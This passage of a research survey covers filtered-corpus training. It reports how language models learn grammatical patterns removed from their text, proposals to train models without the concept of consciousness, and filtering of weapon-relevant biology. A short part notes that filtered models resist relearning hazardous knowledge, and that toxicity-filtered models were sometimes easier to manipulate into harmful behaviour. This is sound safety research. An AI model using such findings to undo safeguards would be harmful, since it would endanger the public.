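The wording of a test also affects how well a model does. Luo and colleagues rewrote multiple-choice questions about everyday situations in the style of around 1800, so that "baking cookies" might become "baking biscuits at the hearth". The rewriting raised TypewriterLM's accuracy from 36.2% to 40.0% and lowered that of a modern Qwen model with 4 billion parameters from 66.2% to 54.0%. A physics problem worded in modern terms could put an old-text model at a similar disadvantage.

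Larger models may overcome some of these problems. Levine and colleagues planned to release a successor comparable to GPT-3 in the summer of 2026, and estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of historical text. The project's page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, talkie-lm, lists only the 13-billion-parameter models. Luo and colleagues expect leaks to become harder to prevent as these projects grow.

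## Removing a grammatical pattern from the training text

A cutoff date can't remove a rule of grammar, because English speakers have followed most of today's rules for centuries. To find out whether a language model can learn a rule without examples of it, researchers delete the sentences that follow the rule and train a new model on the rest. This method, called filtered-corpus training, suits grammar because a program can recognise many grammatical patterns from the form of a sentence. Topics such as consciousness are harder to filter out because people can discuss them in almost any words.

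### How the method works

English has a rule about reflexive pronouns, words such as "themselves" and "herself". These two sentences differ only in the last word:

- Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves.
- Most adults who left Victoria noticed herself.

The second sentence is ungrammatical because the pronoun has to match "most adults", the subject of "noticed". Victoria appears only in a clause that describes the adults. A learner that matched the pronoun to the nearest name would choose the wrong sentence. Linguists call two sentences like these a minimal pair because one is grammatical, the other is not, and they differ as little as possible.

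A researcher could test whether a model needs examples of this pattern as follows:

1. Define the pattern, here a reflexive pronoun whose subject contains a relative clause (such as "who left Victoria").
2. Write a filter, a program that analyses every training sentence and flags those with the pattern.
3. Delete the flagged sentences from one copy of the corpus.
4. Delete the same number of random sentences from another copy, as a control.
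5. Train a new model from random weights on each copy.
6. Compare the two models on minimal pairs.

The researcher doesn't have to ask the model anything about grammar. A sentence's score is the sum

s = Σ log P(word | earlier words),

and the model passes if the grammatical sentence scores higher. In the pair above, everything before the last word is the same, so the last word decides. Suppose the model gives "themselves" a probability of 0.02 and "herself" 0.005. The difference between the scores is ln(0.02 / 0.005), or about 1.39, so the model passes. It might have done so only because "themselves" is the more common word, which is why tests use hundreds of pairs with different words. Guessing gets half of them right. Most of the experiments below use BLiMP, a benchmark whose pairs come from templates and cover 67 types of contrast.

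Sentences that contain the pattern are direct evidence, and the filter should catch them. Indirect evidence consists of sentences that lack the pattern but help a model learn it. For example, "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves" has no relative clause, so it passes the filter, but it shows a reflexive pronoun matching a plural subject when another name is closer.

### Early results

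Patil, Jumelet and colleagues named this method in a 2024 study and applied it to 15 patterns from BLiMP. They removed one pattern at a time from English Wikipedia text and trained new models on what remained. The models kept most of their accuracy on the patterns they had not seen. In *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on this work, Jumelet concludes that language models can generalise from indirect evidence.

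For some patterns, though, the models learned little even from the unfiltered text. Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, rebuilt the 15 filters and found that the one for reflexives after a relative clause matches only about 0.01% of the sentences. They also retested the 2024 models trained on the unfiltered text, which scored just 53.3% on that pattern. A filtered model can therefore score about the same while knowing hardly anything about the pattern.

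Other filters remove a pattern only when it occurs with particular words. The filter for agreement between "those" and its noun deletes sentences whose noun is on BLiMP's word list, but leaves phrases such as "those products". A model trained on the remaining text can learn the rule from other nouns and only has to extend it to the nouns on the list.

### "A beautiful five days"

In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) chose a rare pattern that their models still learned reasonably well. English speakers normally say "five beautiful days", but they can also say "a beautiful five days". The second form is odd because "a" usually goes with a singular noun.

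The researchers found 2,448 examples of the pattern in a corpus of 100 million words, deleted them, and added other text to keep the amount of training text the same. Their test was stricter than an ordinary minimal pair because the model had to prefer the correct phrase to four faulty versions. One version swapped the adjective and the number, and the other three each left out "a", the adjective or the number. Random guessing would succeed (1/2)⁴, or 6.25%, of the time.

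Models trained on the full corpus passed about 70% of the tests, and models trained on text without the pattern passed 47%. If an untrained model would score at chance, which is 6.25%, the filtered models retained (47 − 6.25) / (70 − 6.25), or about 0.64, of the full models' above-chance performance. The filtered models' results also matched people's finer preferences. For example, people accept "a mere five days" more readily than "a beautiful five days", and reject "a blue five pencils" altogether.

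Leakage doesn't seem to explain this. In a final check by hand, the filter caught 17 of 18 examples, so it probably missed some in the corpus. To test how much a few missed examples could matter, the researchers replaced 300 of the original phrases with an invented word order, such as "a five beautiful days". The 300 examples made almost no difference to how well the models learned the invented order.

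An invented word order was also harder for models to learn than the real one, even when it was just as common in the training text. When every phrase like "a beautiful five days" was reordered to match "five beautiful a days", the models scored only 37% on the invented order, but about 43% on the real one, which they had never seen. Either the rest of the corpus or the network itself must favour the real order.

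Misra and Mahowald also removed related constructions, to find out what in the remaining text helped the models learn the missing pattern. They then measured the probability the models assigned to correct examples of that pattern, adjusting for the frequency of the individual words.

| Also removed | Example | Number in corpus | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" with an adjective, number and noun | the usual forty dollars fine | 15,781 | Almost none |
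| "A few", "a couple" and similar phrases | a few plums | 55,373 | Large drop |
| All measures treated as singular, including "a few" | six months is a long time | 62,744 | Large drop |
| Surplus of adjectives over numbers after "a" or "an" | a beautiful day | 571,874 | Large drop |
| Random sentences | | 571,874 | Small drop |

Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made little difference, even though they differ from "a beautiful five days" by only one word. Sentences such as "Five miles is a long way to go", which treat several things as one quantity, were more useful. Treating the days as one quantity is also what makes "a" acceptable before "beautiful five days". The models learned the simpler pattern, too, that adjectives follow "a" or "an" in the corpus about 14.6 times as often as numbers do.

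These related constructions mattered much less when the models had also seen the pattern itself. Models that saw about half of the examples also generally did better when that half contained many different adjectives and nouns than when it repeated the same few.

### Child-sized training texts

Linguists have long debated the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument. It holds that children must be born with some knowledge specific to language, because the sentences they hear fit many possible grammatical rules, yet they reliably settle on the right one. A language model starts without such knowledge. If it learned the right rule from as much language as a child hears, with no direct evidence for that rule, the text would have to contain more information than the argument assumes.

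*A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (Yang, Bisazza and colleagues, 2026) tested this on four patterns central to the debate. The models were trained on 10 to 50 million words, roughly what children hear by age five, mostly from transcribed speech and subtitles. One set of corpora contained no detected direct evidence, and the other contained it at its natural rate, about 0.2% of sentences for question formation and 0.07% for reflexives.

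The table gives accuracy after 50 million words. The last column is for a 5-gram model, a simple statistical program that predicts each word from the four before it.

| Pattern | Grammatical and ungrammatical example | Transformer, with direct evidence (%) | Transformer, without (%) | 5-gram, without (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on questions ("islands") | Who did he trust after seeing Jack? / Who did he trust Jack after seeing? | 76.2 | 72.2 | 61.4 |
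| Question formation | Will the man who did read the book leave? / Did the man who read the book will leave? | 54.1 | 53.8 | 56.9 |
| Reflexives | The boy said the girl likes herself / himself | 62.1 | 65.1 | 43.1 |
| "Wanna" | When do you wanna laugh? / Who do you wanna laugh? | 75.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 |

Yang and colleagues stress that the transformers score above chance on all four patterns without direct evidence, even after only 10 million words. But for question formation, the table provides little evidence that they learned the rule. The 5-gram model did better on those pairs, although it can't connect words outside a five-word span. The transformers' retained share would be (53.8 − 50) / (54.1 − 50), or 0.93, but both scores are close to the 50% expected from guessing. Even after 100 million words with direct evidence, accuracy was only 51.9%.

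The result for reflexives is more convincing, because the 5-gram model scored below 50% and the transformers improved as the corpus grew. The result for islands is also convincing, though the transformers did worse on one of the three types. For "wanna", short word sequences probably provide much of the answer, since the 5-gram model scored 74.6%. Removing direct evidence raised the transformers' score on this pattern. Yang and colleagues suggest that deleting so many other questions made questions with "wanna" relatively more common.

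Children still learn these rules better from a similar amount of language. In the studies the researchers collected, children's accuracy on reflexives rose from 57.5% at about four to 89.4% at about six, while the models reached only 73.1% after 100 million words. The children's tests differed from the models', since the children acted out sentences or produced their own. Children also see what people are talking about, but this can't be essential, because blind children learn language too. Building in preferences that researchers have attributed to children, such as paying more attention to recent words, improved the models' general grammar but didn't consistently help with these four patterns.

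### When indirect evidence fails or misleads

Another way to control the evidence is to add an invented word, which cannot already be in the corpus. *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) describes such an experiment, named after the "wug" test that psychologists use with children. According to *Under the Influence* (2026), models learned from direct evidence, such as a sentence in which the new word "loves herself", but failed to generalise from indirect evidence.

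This is harder than learning "a beautiful five days" without examples, because there the models could draw on tens of thousands of related phrases made of familiar words. They can learn whether a new word like "wug" is a "he" or a "she" only from the few sentences in which it appears.

Indirect evidence can also mislead a model. English speakers say "the magician made the rabbit disappear" but not "the magician disappeared the rabbit". One theory is that children learn to avoid the second form by hearing the first used where the second would have been shorter. *Disentangling Statistical Preemption from Entrenchment in Language Models' Avoidance of Overgeneralization* (2026) tests this theory by measuring a model's predictions just before and after it trains on sentences of the first form. If the theory applied to the model, this training should have made the second form less probable. Instead,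 the model's predictions for the two forms tended to change in the same direction. The model seems to have learned from these sentences that the two forms are alike.

### Searching for the evidence

Misra and Mahowald could test only the related constructions they thought of. Dai and colleagues looked for indirect evidence without deciding in advance what it would be. They used influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a particular behaviour of the model.

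The obvious way to measure this would be to delete one sentence, retrain the model and test it again, but repeating that for 2.4 million sentences is impossible. An influence function estimates the result from a single trained model. Let f be the model's error on a set of minimal pairs. If sentence i is removed from a corpus of N sentences, f changes by about

(1/N) qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ.

Here gᵢ lists how the model's error on sentence i changes as each weight changes, and q does the same for its error on the minimal pairs. If the two lists point in similar directions, changing the weights to predict the sentence better also reduces the error on the minimal pairs. Ignoring H, suppose a model has only two weights and q = (1, 2). A sentence with g = (3, 1) gives 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5, so removing it would increase the error on the minimal pairs. A sentence with g = (2, −3) gives −4, so removing it would reduce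 that error. The matrix H describes how strongly the rest of the corpus constrains the weights. A weight that many other sentences depend on will hardly change when one sentence is removed.

H is far too large to invert for a network with 67 million weights, so the researchers used an approximation. They also adjusted the scores so that sentences with unusually large errors would not dominate. The resulting scores are rough and can miss cases where many sentences teach the same thing, so the researchers used them only to rank the sentences, then retrained models to check the ranking.

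The researchers trained five models on Wikipedia text, each with different starting weights, and studied the 15 patterns from the 2024 study. For each pattern, they used up to 462 minimal pairs to rank the training sentences by influence and kept the remaining pairs for testing. They set aside every sentence that matched the pattern's filter and selected the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the corpus. They then deleted these 60,000 sentences and retrained each model from its original starting weights. As a control, they deleted 60,000 random sentences with matching lengths and similarly common words.

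Deleting the influential sentences hurt performance more than deleting the random ones for all 15 patterns in all five models. Averaged across the models, the difference ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points by pattern, with a median of about 12. The table shows six of the patterns.

| Pattern | Grammatical / ungrammatical | Full corpus (%) | Random sentences deleted (%) | Influential sentences deleted (%) | Extra drop (points) |
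|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verb agreement | This goose isn't / weren't bothering Edward | 92.6 | 93.1 | 89.9 | 3.2 |
| Verb after a relative clause | Boys that aren't disturbing Natalie suffer / suffers | 73.6 | 76.5 | 64.2 | 12.3 |
| Reflexive after a relative clause | Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves / herself | 59.1 | 62.1 | 33.6 | 28.6 |
| "Ever" in questions | Should I ever join? / I should ever join. | 31.0 | 33.0 | 3.7 | 29.3 |
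| "Ever" after "only" | Only / Even Bill would ever complain | 81.9 | 83.9 | 42.0 | 41.9 |
| Reflexive moved forward | It's herself who Karen criticized / criticized Karen | 55.4 | 50.7 | 6.3 | 44.4 |

Some of the largest drops are hard to interpret because the original models had not learned those patterns. A model that guessed would score about 50%, but on "ever" in questions the original models scored only 31%. The retrained models' scores of 3.7% and 6.3% mean that they strongly preferred the ungrammatical sentences. In the last pair, for example, they may have done so because "who criticized Karen" is a more common word order than "who Karen criticized". Dai and colleagues also suspect that, for poorly learned patterns, the deletions may only have changed how the models responded to BLiMP's templates.

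The main result doesn't depend on the three patterns on which the original models scored below 60%. Without them, the median extra drop is still about 11 points. The effect of deleting the influential sentences for one pattern is also fairly specific to that pattern. Deleting them lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, but on other patterns by only 0.3.

### What the influential sentences have in common

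The influential sentences might matter only because they share words with the test. To check this, the researchers deleted the 60,000 sentences whose vocabulary best matched the minimal pairs, again leaving out direct evidence. This usually did little more damage than deleting random sentences. The influential sentences also shared only slightly more vocabulary with the pairs than random ones did.

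The influential sentences had much more in common with the pattern's structure than random sentences did. A filter checks several conditions, and a sentence can meet some without meeting all. For the 11 patterns where this comparison was possible, the influential sentences met the structural conditions between 1.3 and 62 times as often as random ones, with a median of 4.7. The ESPN sentence, which is one of the influential ones, has a reflexive pronoun whose verb has a subject, but no relative clause inside that subject.

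Patterns from the same area of grammar, such as two kinds of verb agreement, also shared more of their influential sentences (11.7% on average) than patterns from different areas (5.8%). Grouping the patterns by shared sentences recovered three of the five areas that contain more than one pattern. The researchers had not given the model or the method any information about these areas, although linguists had designed the minimal pairs and filters.

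Some of the influential sentences are direct examples of the pattern that the filters were meant to remove. For agreement between "those" and its noun, one such sentence is "It is not positioned to compete with those products", whose noun isn't on the filter's list. Dai and colleagues did not check a sample by hand to see how many other direct examples remained. They expect few because most of the filters are strict, but the word lists let some through by design.

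Sentences containing the pattern (direct evidence) were still the most influential individually. For sentences such as "There aren't many lights darkening", direct evidence made up 1.2% of the corpus but 90% of the 100 most influential sentences. Its share of the top 60,000 was only 14.9%, because there are many more indirect sentences. Across the 15 patterns, the median share of direct evidence in the top 60,000 was 5.7%.

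For five patterns, the researchers also deleted 60,000 sentences of direct evidence, which did less damage than deleting the indirect evidence. But they had chosen the indirect sentences for their influence and the direct ones at random, and some direct evidence remained. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a typical indirect sentence helps the model more than a typical direct one.

*Under the Influence* points to a more basic limit. Dai and colleagues left the direct evidence in the corpus when they ranked and deleted the indirect evidence. Their experiment shows that an ordinary model relies on related sentences, but not that those sentences are enough to learn the pattern. Misra and Mahowald provide better evidence on that question because they removed both the direct and the indirect evidence.

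### From training text to a part of the network

The same technique can trace a part of the network instead of its answers. In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) applied it to attention heads, the parts of a transformer that collect information from earlier tokens. They focused on induction heads, which continue repeated sequences. If "Karen criticized" appeared earlier in a text and "Karen" appears again, an induction head makes "criticized" more likely to come next.

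The researchers replaced the error on minimal pairs in the formula with a measure of how well a head does this job, and considered only that head's own weights. They then retrained small Pythia models, with 14 to 160 million parameters, through the period when these heads normally form. Removing the most influential examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed the heads, and repeating those examples made them form sooner. Removing or repeating random examples had almost no effect. Testing both removal and repetition gives good evidence that the influential examples affect how quickly the heads form.

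Many of the most influential examples contained little ordinary prose. They included computer code, mathematical markup, database entries and a meaningless string that repeated "Aczg". The researchers had a language model describe the patterns in such examples and write programs to generate more of them. Adding this generated text raised the induction score of all four models by about 10–16%.

However, no small set of texts was essential. The heads eventually became about equally strong whichever examples the researchers left out or repeated, and they kept developing even when the researchers temporarily ignored 95% of the examples. Repetition occurs throughout the corpus, and the influential examples mainly contain more of it.

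A model therefore needs much less human input to form an induction head than to learn reflexive pronouns. This fits the finding by Yamaguchi and colleagues that training models on brackets helps them look back for the right item but does little for their grammar. A program can generate endless repetition without any rules of English, but it can produce useful examples of "themselves" only if someone has given it the rule for using the word.

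### Reconstructed from related sentences

The models in these experiments learned some patterns without seeing them, but their training text was written by people who knew those patterns. Someone who writes "five miles is a long way to go" treats five miles as a single quantity, and someone who writes "a beautiful five days" treats five days the same way. In the terms used here, the models reconstructed the pattern rather than rediscovering it, because their training text contained many traces of people using the same grammar.

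The network's own inductive bias probably helped it learn the pattern, which gives some support to rediscovery, since transformers learned some patterns that other kinds of model did not. But if bias were the whole explanation, removing the related constructions should have made no more difference than removing random text. It made much more difference in the experiments by Misra and Mahowald and by Dai and colleagues.

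Even the smallest words contain such traces. Yang, Getz and Wilcox (2026), in *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning*, studied words such as "the", "of" and "is" by rewriting Wikipedia text, an approach that other researchers have used to study numbers. Models trained on the normal text scored 72.7% on a selection of BLiMP pairs. When the researchers deleted these words from both the training text and the test, accuracy fell to 60.7%. When they left the words' positions alone but shuffled which word went where, it was 67.0%. The models evidently learn part of their grammar from the fact that people use "the" before a noun and "is" with a verb. (A 5-gram model scored 55.5% on the same pairs, so some of them are solvable without much grammar.)

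Even with a stricter filter, the model would still be reconstructing the pattern from human text rather than rediscovering it. A researcher could delete every reflexive pronoun, then every relative clause, then every sentence in which a verb agrees with its subject. Each step would remove more of the human evidence, but nearly every English sentence shares some grammatical rules with the others, so removing every trace of English grammar would leave almost no sentences in the corpus.

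## Removing an idea from the training text

A sentence can depend on an idea such as consciousness without mentioning it. "She pretended not to see that he had been crying" contains no word that a filter for consciousness would look for, but it makes sense only to a reader who assumes that he was sad, that she noticed, and that she could hide that she had noticed. A filter that deletes "consciousness" and its synonyms therefore removes explicit discussion of the idea but leaves most of the text that depends on it.

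Šekrst (2026) argues in *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* that a corpus without the concept of consciousness would also have to leave out thinking, understanding, reasoning and perception, which would leave little human knowledge. People have still proposed training a model on such a corpus, because ordinary language models learned from countless people describing their experience, and this makes it hard to interpret what the models say about their own.

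Having the concept of consciousness is different from being conscious. A mouse may have experiences without any concept of them, and a model might learn to use the concept without having any experiences.

### The proposed test

In *Is Anyone Home?*, a 2017 Scientific American article, the philosopher Susan Schneider and the astrophysicist Edwin Turner proposed a test for conscious machines. They point out that nearly every adult easily understands stories about ghosts, life after death, or two people swapping bodies. They think we understand these stories because we know from our own experience what it is like to have a mind, and that a machine without experiences would struggle to understand them.

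Their test has several levels. An examiner might start by asking whether the machine thinks of itself as anything more than its physical parts, then move on to body swapping and later to the philosophy of consciousness. At the hardest level, the machine would have to come up with such an idea by itself. To stop it from repeating people, its developers would keep it away from the internet and from information about consciousness and the brain. Schneider and Turner regard a pass as sufficient evidence of consciousness. A failure would prove little, since a human infant would fail too.

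Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI, described a similar experiment in Stanford eCorner's *A Test for AI Consciousness* (2023). The training data would cover balls, castles and toys, and people would mention only the most superficial aspects of their experience. Someone would then describe consciousness to the system. He would find it convincing if the system recognised the description as something it had been feeling but hadn't known how to express. He thought the experiment would have to wait for systems that learn from much less data, presumably because nobody could write trillions of words so carefully.

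### A plan to carry it out

In 2026, two people published a plan online that avoids this problem by starting with ordinary text and removing any passages that mention consciousness or similar ideas. They would copy the architecture and most of the training of Kimi K2, an open Chinese model with 1 trillion parameters. They estimate that computation would cost $3–30 million and data preparation about $1 million more. They would first run a small trial for less than $100,000.

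The plan doesn't settle what to remove, and it suggests asking philosophers to sort the possible content into categories. Pain is a difficult case because it is unclear whether a filter that removes discussions of pain should also remove a biology textbook's description of how organisms react to harmful stimuli. The plan would combine several methods to find the unwanted text, including having language models read the documents. An independent tester would try to sneak mentions of consciousness past the filter. Both the kept and the removed text would be published so that others could look for mistakes.

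They hope the experiment will help explain a puzzling result about ordinary models. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) told Llama 3.3 70B to keep focusing on its own focus, then asked whether it was conscious. When they suppressed features related to deception and role-play, the model almost always said yes. When they strengthened those features, it usually said no. One explanation is that the model represents itself as conscious and its denials as lies. Another is that it learned from human text that nearly everyone who can speak is conscious, so a denial resembles a lie whether or not it is true. If a model trained without the idea of consciousness showed the same pattern once it knew the necessary words, the second explanation would become less likely.

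However, models may have no hidden belief in their own consciousness to explain. Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, asked open models with 0.6 to 120 billion parameters more than a hundred questions about consciousness and experience. The models consistently attributed consciousness to people but not to themselves. Classifiers trained to detect a model's beliefs from its internal activity gave no clear evidence that these denials were untruthful.

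Filtering the pretraining text would not be enough, because models can also pick up ideas in post-training. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, traced the self-descriptions of Pythia and OLMo 2 models through 66 saved copies from pretraining and, for OLMo 2, three stages of post-training. Standard denials of consciousness were almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the example conversations used afterwards. For OLMo 2, these conversations contained about 0.6 billion tokens, or 0.015% as many as the 4 trillion in pretraining. Without the markers that show whose turn it is to speak, the models' self-descriptions largely reverted to what they had been before post-training. Experimenters would therefore have to filter the conversations too, or test the base model. Šekrst also argues that if training makes a model's claims of consciousness worthless as evidence, it makes its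 denials worthless too.

### How large the model must be

The plan calls for a very large model because Anima Labs, a group that studies how language models behave, has reported that interesting introspective abilities appear only in models with at least 70 billion parameters. In the discussion that followed, one commenter said this figure was one member's view, not the group's consensus. Another expected interesting results at around 30 billion.

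How large the model must be depends on what the experiment is meant to detect. If the experiment tests whether a model can reconstruct the idea from ordinary human writing, the model only needs to be good enough to follow that writing and answer questions about it. Testing whether a model can observe its own states may require a much larger model, in which case a negative result from a small one would mean little.

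Smaller versions are already under way. One commenter had trained models of about 3 billion parameters and planned final ones of about 8 billion, but had spent the previous month or so improving the filters, worried that someone would find obvious discussions of consciousness in the training text after the project reported a positive result. None of these projects appears to have published results by early December 2026.

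A small test in Šekrst's paper on hallucinations cannot substitute for removing an idea from the training text. A BERT model associated with Wikipedia text was asked whether anyone had survived the *Titanic*, and it gave a plain, factual answer that did not mention experience. That omission is uninformative because Wikipedia has articles on consciousness and this kind of model cannot write new text.

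### Too much text or too little

Fiction conveys much about mental life without naming it. Characters wonder, remember and deceive each other, and the reader has to keep track of what each of them knows. *Capability Provenance in Language Models* (2026), a study listed by MATS, a research training programme, gives some idea of how much models learn from this. When the researchers made a model forget text about literature, its score on a test of everyday social reasoning fell more than in their random comparisons. The test requires some understanding of what people think and feel, though it is not about consciousness.

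Letters, court testimony and advice columns depend on the same understanding as fiction, so leaving out fiction would not remove the idea from the training text. A more realistic approach would be to train several models with increasingly strict filters. If the concept weakens steadily as the filters get stricter, it probably came from the text. If it stops weakening at some point, the model may have another source, or it may be relying on traces that none of the filters can find.

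A filter can also be so strict that the model doesn't understand the question. Udell and Schwitzgebel, in *Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness*, say that the test needs an "epistemic sweet spot". The machine should be able to discuss a film about two people who swap jobs, but unless it is conscious, it should have trouble with one about two people who swap bodies. *Ilya Sutskever's test for AI consciousness* points out that even the reply Sutskever hopes for contains the words "feeling" and "know", which the model would have to learn somewhere. It also notes that the model might say the description fits only partly.

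One commenter on the 2026 plan, who was working on a similar project, suggested testing for intuitions instead of words. For example, many people find it conceivable that someone else sees red where they see green, or that a mind could exist apart from its body. They also feel that they can be wrong about what an experience means but not about having it. The commenter thinks a filtered model that developed all of these intuitions would be very strong evidence that it has experiences like ours.

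That conclusion is too strong, because the model would still have learned from people who have these intuitions. A story about a man who wakes up in his neighbour's body separates mind from body without mentioning either idea. Language models can reconstruct a missing grammatical pattern from related sentences, and Claude's stories conveyed emotions without naming them, so a filtered model could plausibly reconstruct these intuitions too. Wu and Xiao's agents avoid this problem because they learned no human language. Wu and Xiao speculate about whether such agents could invent a word for consciousness, but their own agents did only simpler things.

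Even a perfect filter would not convince everyone that the model was conscious. Udell and Schwitzgebel call this the "audience problem". People want such a test because they suspect that a machine could talk convincingly about experience without having any. If the machine passes, its answers will also have a mechanical explanation, and those people can reasonably ask whether that explanation is enough to account for them. The experiment is better suited to finding where the concept comes from.

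### Filtering love as well

To tell whether consciousness is a special case, the experimenters could train another model the same way but filter out a different idea, such as love, as suggested in the 2026 discussion. One commenter thought this should be the first experiment, because it would show how readily a model reconstructs a missing idea in general.

The results for the two ideas could be compared by their retained shares. If a model trained without explicit mentions of love kept 0.6 of its measured concept of love, a retained share of 0.6 for consciousness would not be unusual, but 0.9 would need further explanation. The table gives the main possibilities.

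| Consciousness | Love | Likely meaning | Possible alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns | Returns | The model reconstructs many human ideas from ordinary text | Both filters missed too much |
| Returns | Does not return | Consciousness may have a source other than human text | Ordinary writing contains more traces of consciousness |
| Does not return | Returns | The model has no independent source for consciousness | The consciousness filter was stricter |
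| Does not return | Does not return | The model needs explicit text to form either idea | The model is too weak, or the filters removed too much |

The comparison is fair only if the filters for consciousness and love are about equally thorough. This is hard to arrange, because people refer to knowing, seeing and wanting far more often than to love. Love is also a feeling, so it is related to consciousness, and a thorough filter for one would remove much of the evidence for the other. Adding a concept such as money, which is common but not a mental state, would help show whether ideas about the mind return more easily than others.

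Neither control tests the reply that Sutskever hoped for. Hunger would make a useful control, because a language model has no stomach and needs no food. Researchers could remove mentions of hunger from the training text and then describe hunger to the model. If the model said it had been feeling hungry all along, a similar reply about consciousness would be weak evidence that the model is conscious.

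### Facts are easier to remove

Filtering has worked much better for technical facts. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep language models from learning biology that might help someone make a weapon. They used a language model to extract technical terms from 24,453 relevant documents. Their strongest filter removed every document containing at least two of those terms, or 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens of filtered or unfiltered text.

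Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on a standard multiple-choice test with four options, so the researchers removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version of the test in which the model judged each answer without seeing the others. The filtered models did about as well as chance on that version, and they showed no noticeable loss of knowledge in other subjects.

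The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The researchers trained the filtered models further on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. The models remained substantially resistant to relearning it through 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models whose developers had tried to suppress the knowledge after training. Anthropic has described similar filtering for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A classifier scores every document before pretraining, and the developers discard the most harmful ones.

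A specific fact probably appears in fewer documents than an everyday concept does. Suppose that 50 documents in a corpus state a certain fact about a virus, while 100 million make sense only to a reader with some concept of mental life. A filter that catches 99% of each would leave, on average, 0.5 documents that state the fact and 1 million that depend on the concept. A model also can't easily work out from the rest of biology which mutation lets a virus spread through the air, because finding that out usually takes an experiment. But it can learn a lot about seeing and knowing from how people behave in stories.

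In earlier work by other researchers, models trained on text filtered for toxic or harmful content were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than unfiltered models. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small part of the corpus, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which need no precise knowledge. They did not test everyday concepts. A model could pick up the concept of consciousness, like a tendency, from almost any part of the corpus.

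The filtered models could use the missing facts when the prompt supplied them. In a test of 1,000 questions, they performed well when the prompt included the abstract of a relevant biology paper. This partly answers the worry that a filtered model would not understand questions about consciousness, since the prompt could explain the concept. It also weakens Sutskever's test, because a model that talks sensibly about consciousness after reading a description may just be using that description. The informative parts of its answer would be those the description didn't cover.

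*Deep Ignorance* also suggests measuring what a filter has removed by counting how many examples the model needs to relearn it. If a model trained without text about consciousness needed only a few, it probably already had most of what makes up the concept. Needing as many as the biology models did would mean the filter had removed much more than the words. The number may depend on the model's size, however, and the biology models were not very capable. Even the unfiltered one got only about half of the standard questions right, and a stronger model might work out some of the missing facts by itself.

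## Where language models get their representation of numbers

A filter for an idea such as consciousness has to find every passage that depends on it. Numbers written in digits are much easier to find, and researchers can replace them without changing the rest of the text. Fu and colleagues replaced numbers in this way to find out how language models come to group numbers by their remainders. They also trained models on sums alone, with no human writing.

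The expression n mod T means the remainder when n is divided by T. For example, 437 mod 10 is 7, the last digit, and 437 mod 2 is 1, because 437 is odd. A person can see both from the digits, but these models receive 437 as a single token with a vector that is random at the start of training, so they have to learn which numbers share a remainder.

### Round numbers leave a pattern

The first sign of such grouping came from the Fourier transform, which measures how strongly a series of values repeats at each possible period. Imagine a tiny corpus in which 0 and 10 each occur five times and every other number from 0 to 19 occurs once. To test for a period of T, picture a clock face with T hours. Each number n adds an arrow that points to hour n, going round as often as necessary, and the arrow's length is the number's count x(n). The strength of the period is the length of all the arrows added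 together:

strength(T) = |Σ x(n) e^(−2πi n/T)|.

On a ten-hour clock, the long arrows for 0 and 10 point the same way, and the strength is 8. On a four-hour clock, 10 is two and a half turns, so its arrow points opposite to the arrow for 0 and the strength is 0. The strength is also 8 for periods of 2 and 5. The peak at period 2 appears only because 0 and 10 are both even, so it does not show that the corpus treats even numbers differently from odd ones.

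Real text has the same bias. According to *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), twelve numbers in a large sample of web text occur at least twice as often as each of the two numbers on either side. They are the multiples of ten from 20 to 100, plus 45, 75 and 95.

For token vectors, researchers apply the same calculation to each component and combine the results. Zhou, Fu and colleagues found peaks at periods of 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 in GPT-2 XL and similar patterns in other language models (*Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, 2024). Fu and colleagues later found peaks at 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined, including word vectors from the 2010s and models that aren't transformers. They also found these peaks in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text.

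Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, compared eight models from three families and found that all shared the same 63 strongest frequencies. But if the counts of numbers in the training data already have peaks at these frequencies, models can share them without having learned anything about remainders.

OLMo 2 32B is an exception to the pattern. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model's number vectors show little sign of these waves, although it gets only 0.05% of additions and 0.37% of subtractions wrong. In a small Llama model, however, the waves do seem to matter. When the researchers adjusted the vectors of four numbers that didn't fit the pattern so that they did, errors in additions involving those numbers fell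 from 17.6% to 13.0%.

### Why a peak is not enough

A peak at period 10 means that numbers with different last digits have different vectors on average. A probe may still be unable to tell the groups apart. Fu and colleagues show this with a representation that places each number on a line at

e(n) = A (n mod 10) + B ⌊n/10⌋,

where ⌊n/10⌋ is the number without its last digit. Let A be 1. If B is 0.001, then 437 lies at 7.043, and all the other numbers that end in 7 are close by. A linear probe can easily separate the ten groups. If B is 10, the formula simply gives n, and the numbers ending in 7 are spread along the whole line. A linear probe can assign only one unbroken stretch of the line to each last digit, so for the numbers from 0 to 999 its accuracy can't exceed 10.9%, compared with 10% for guessing. The peak is equally strong in both cases because it depends only on A.

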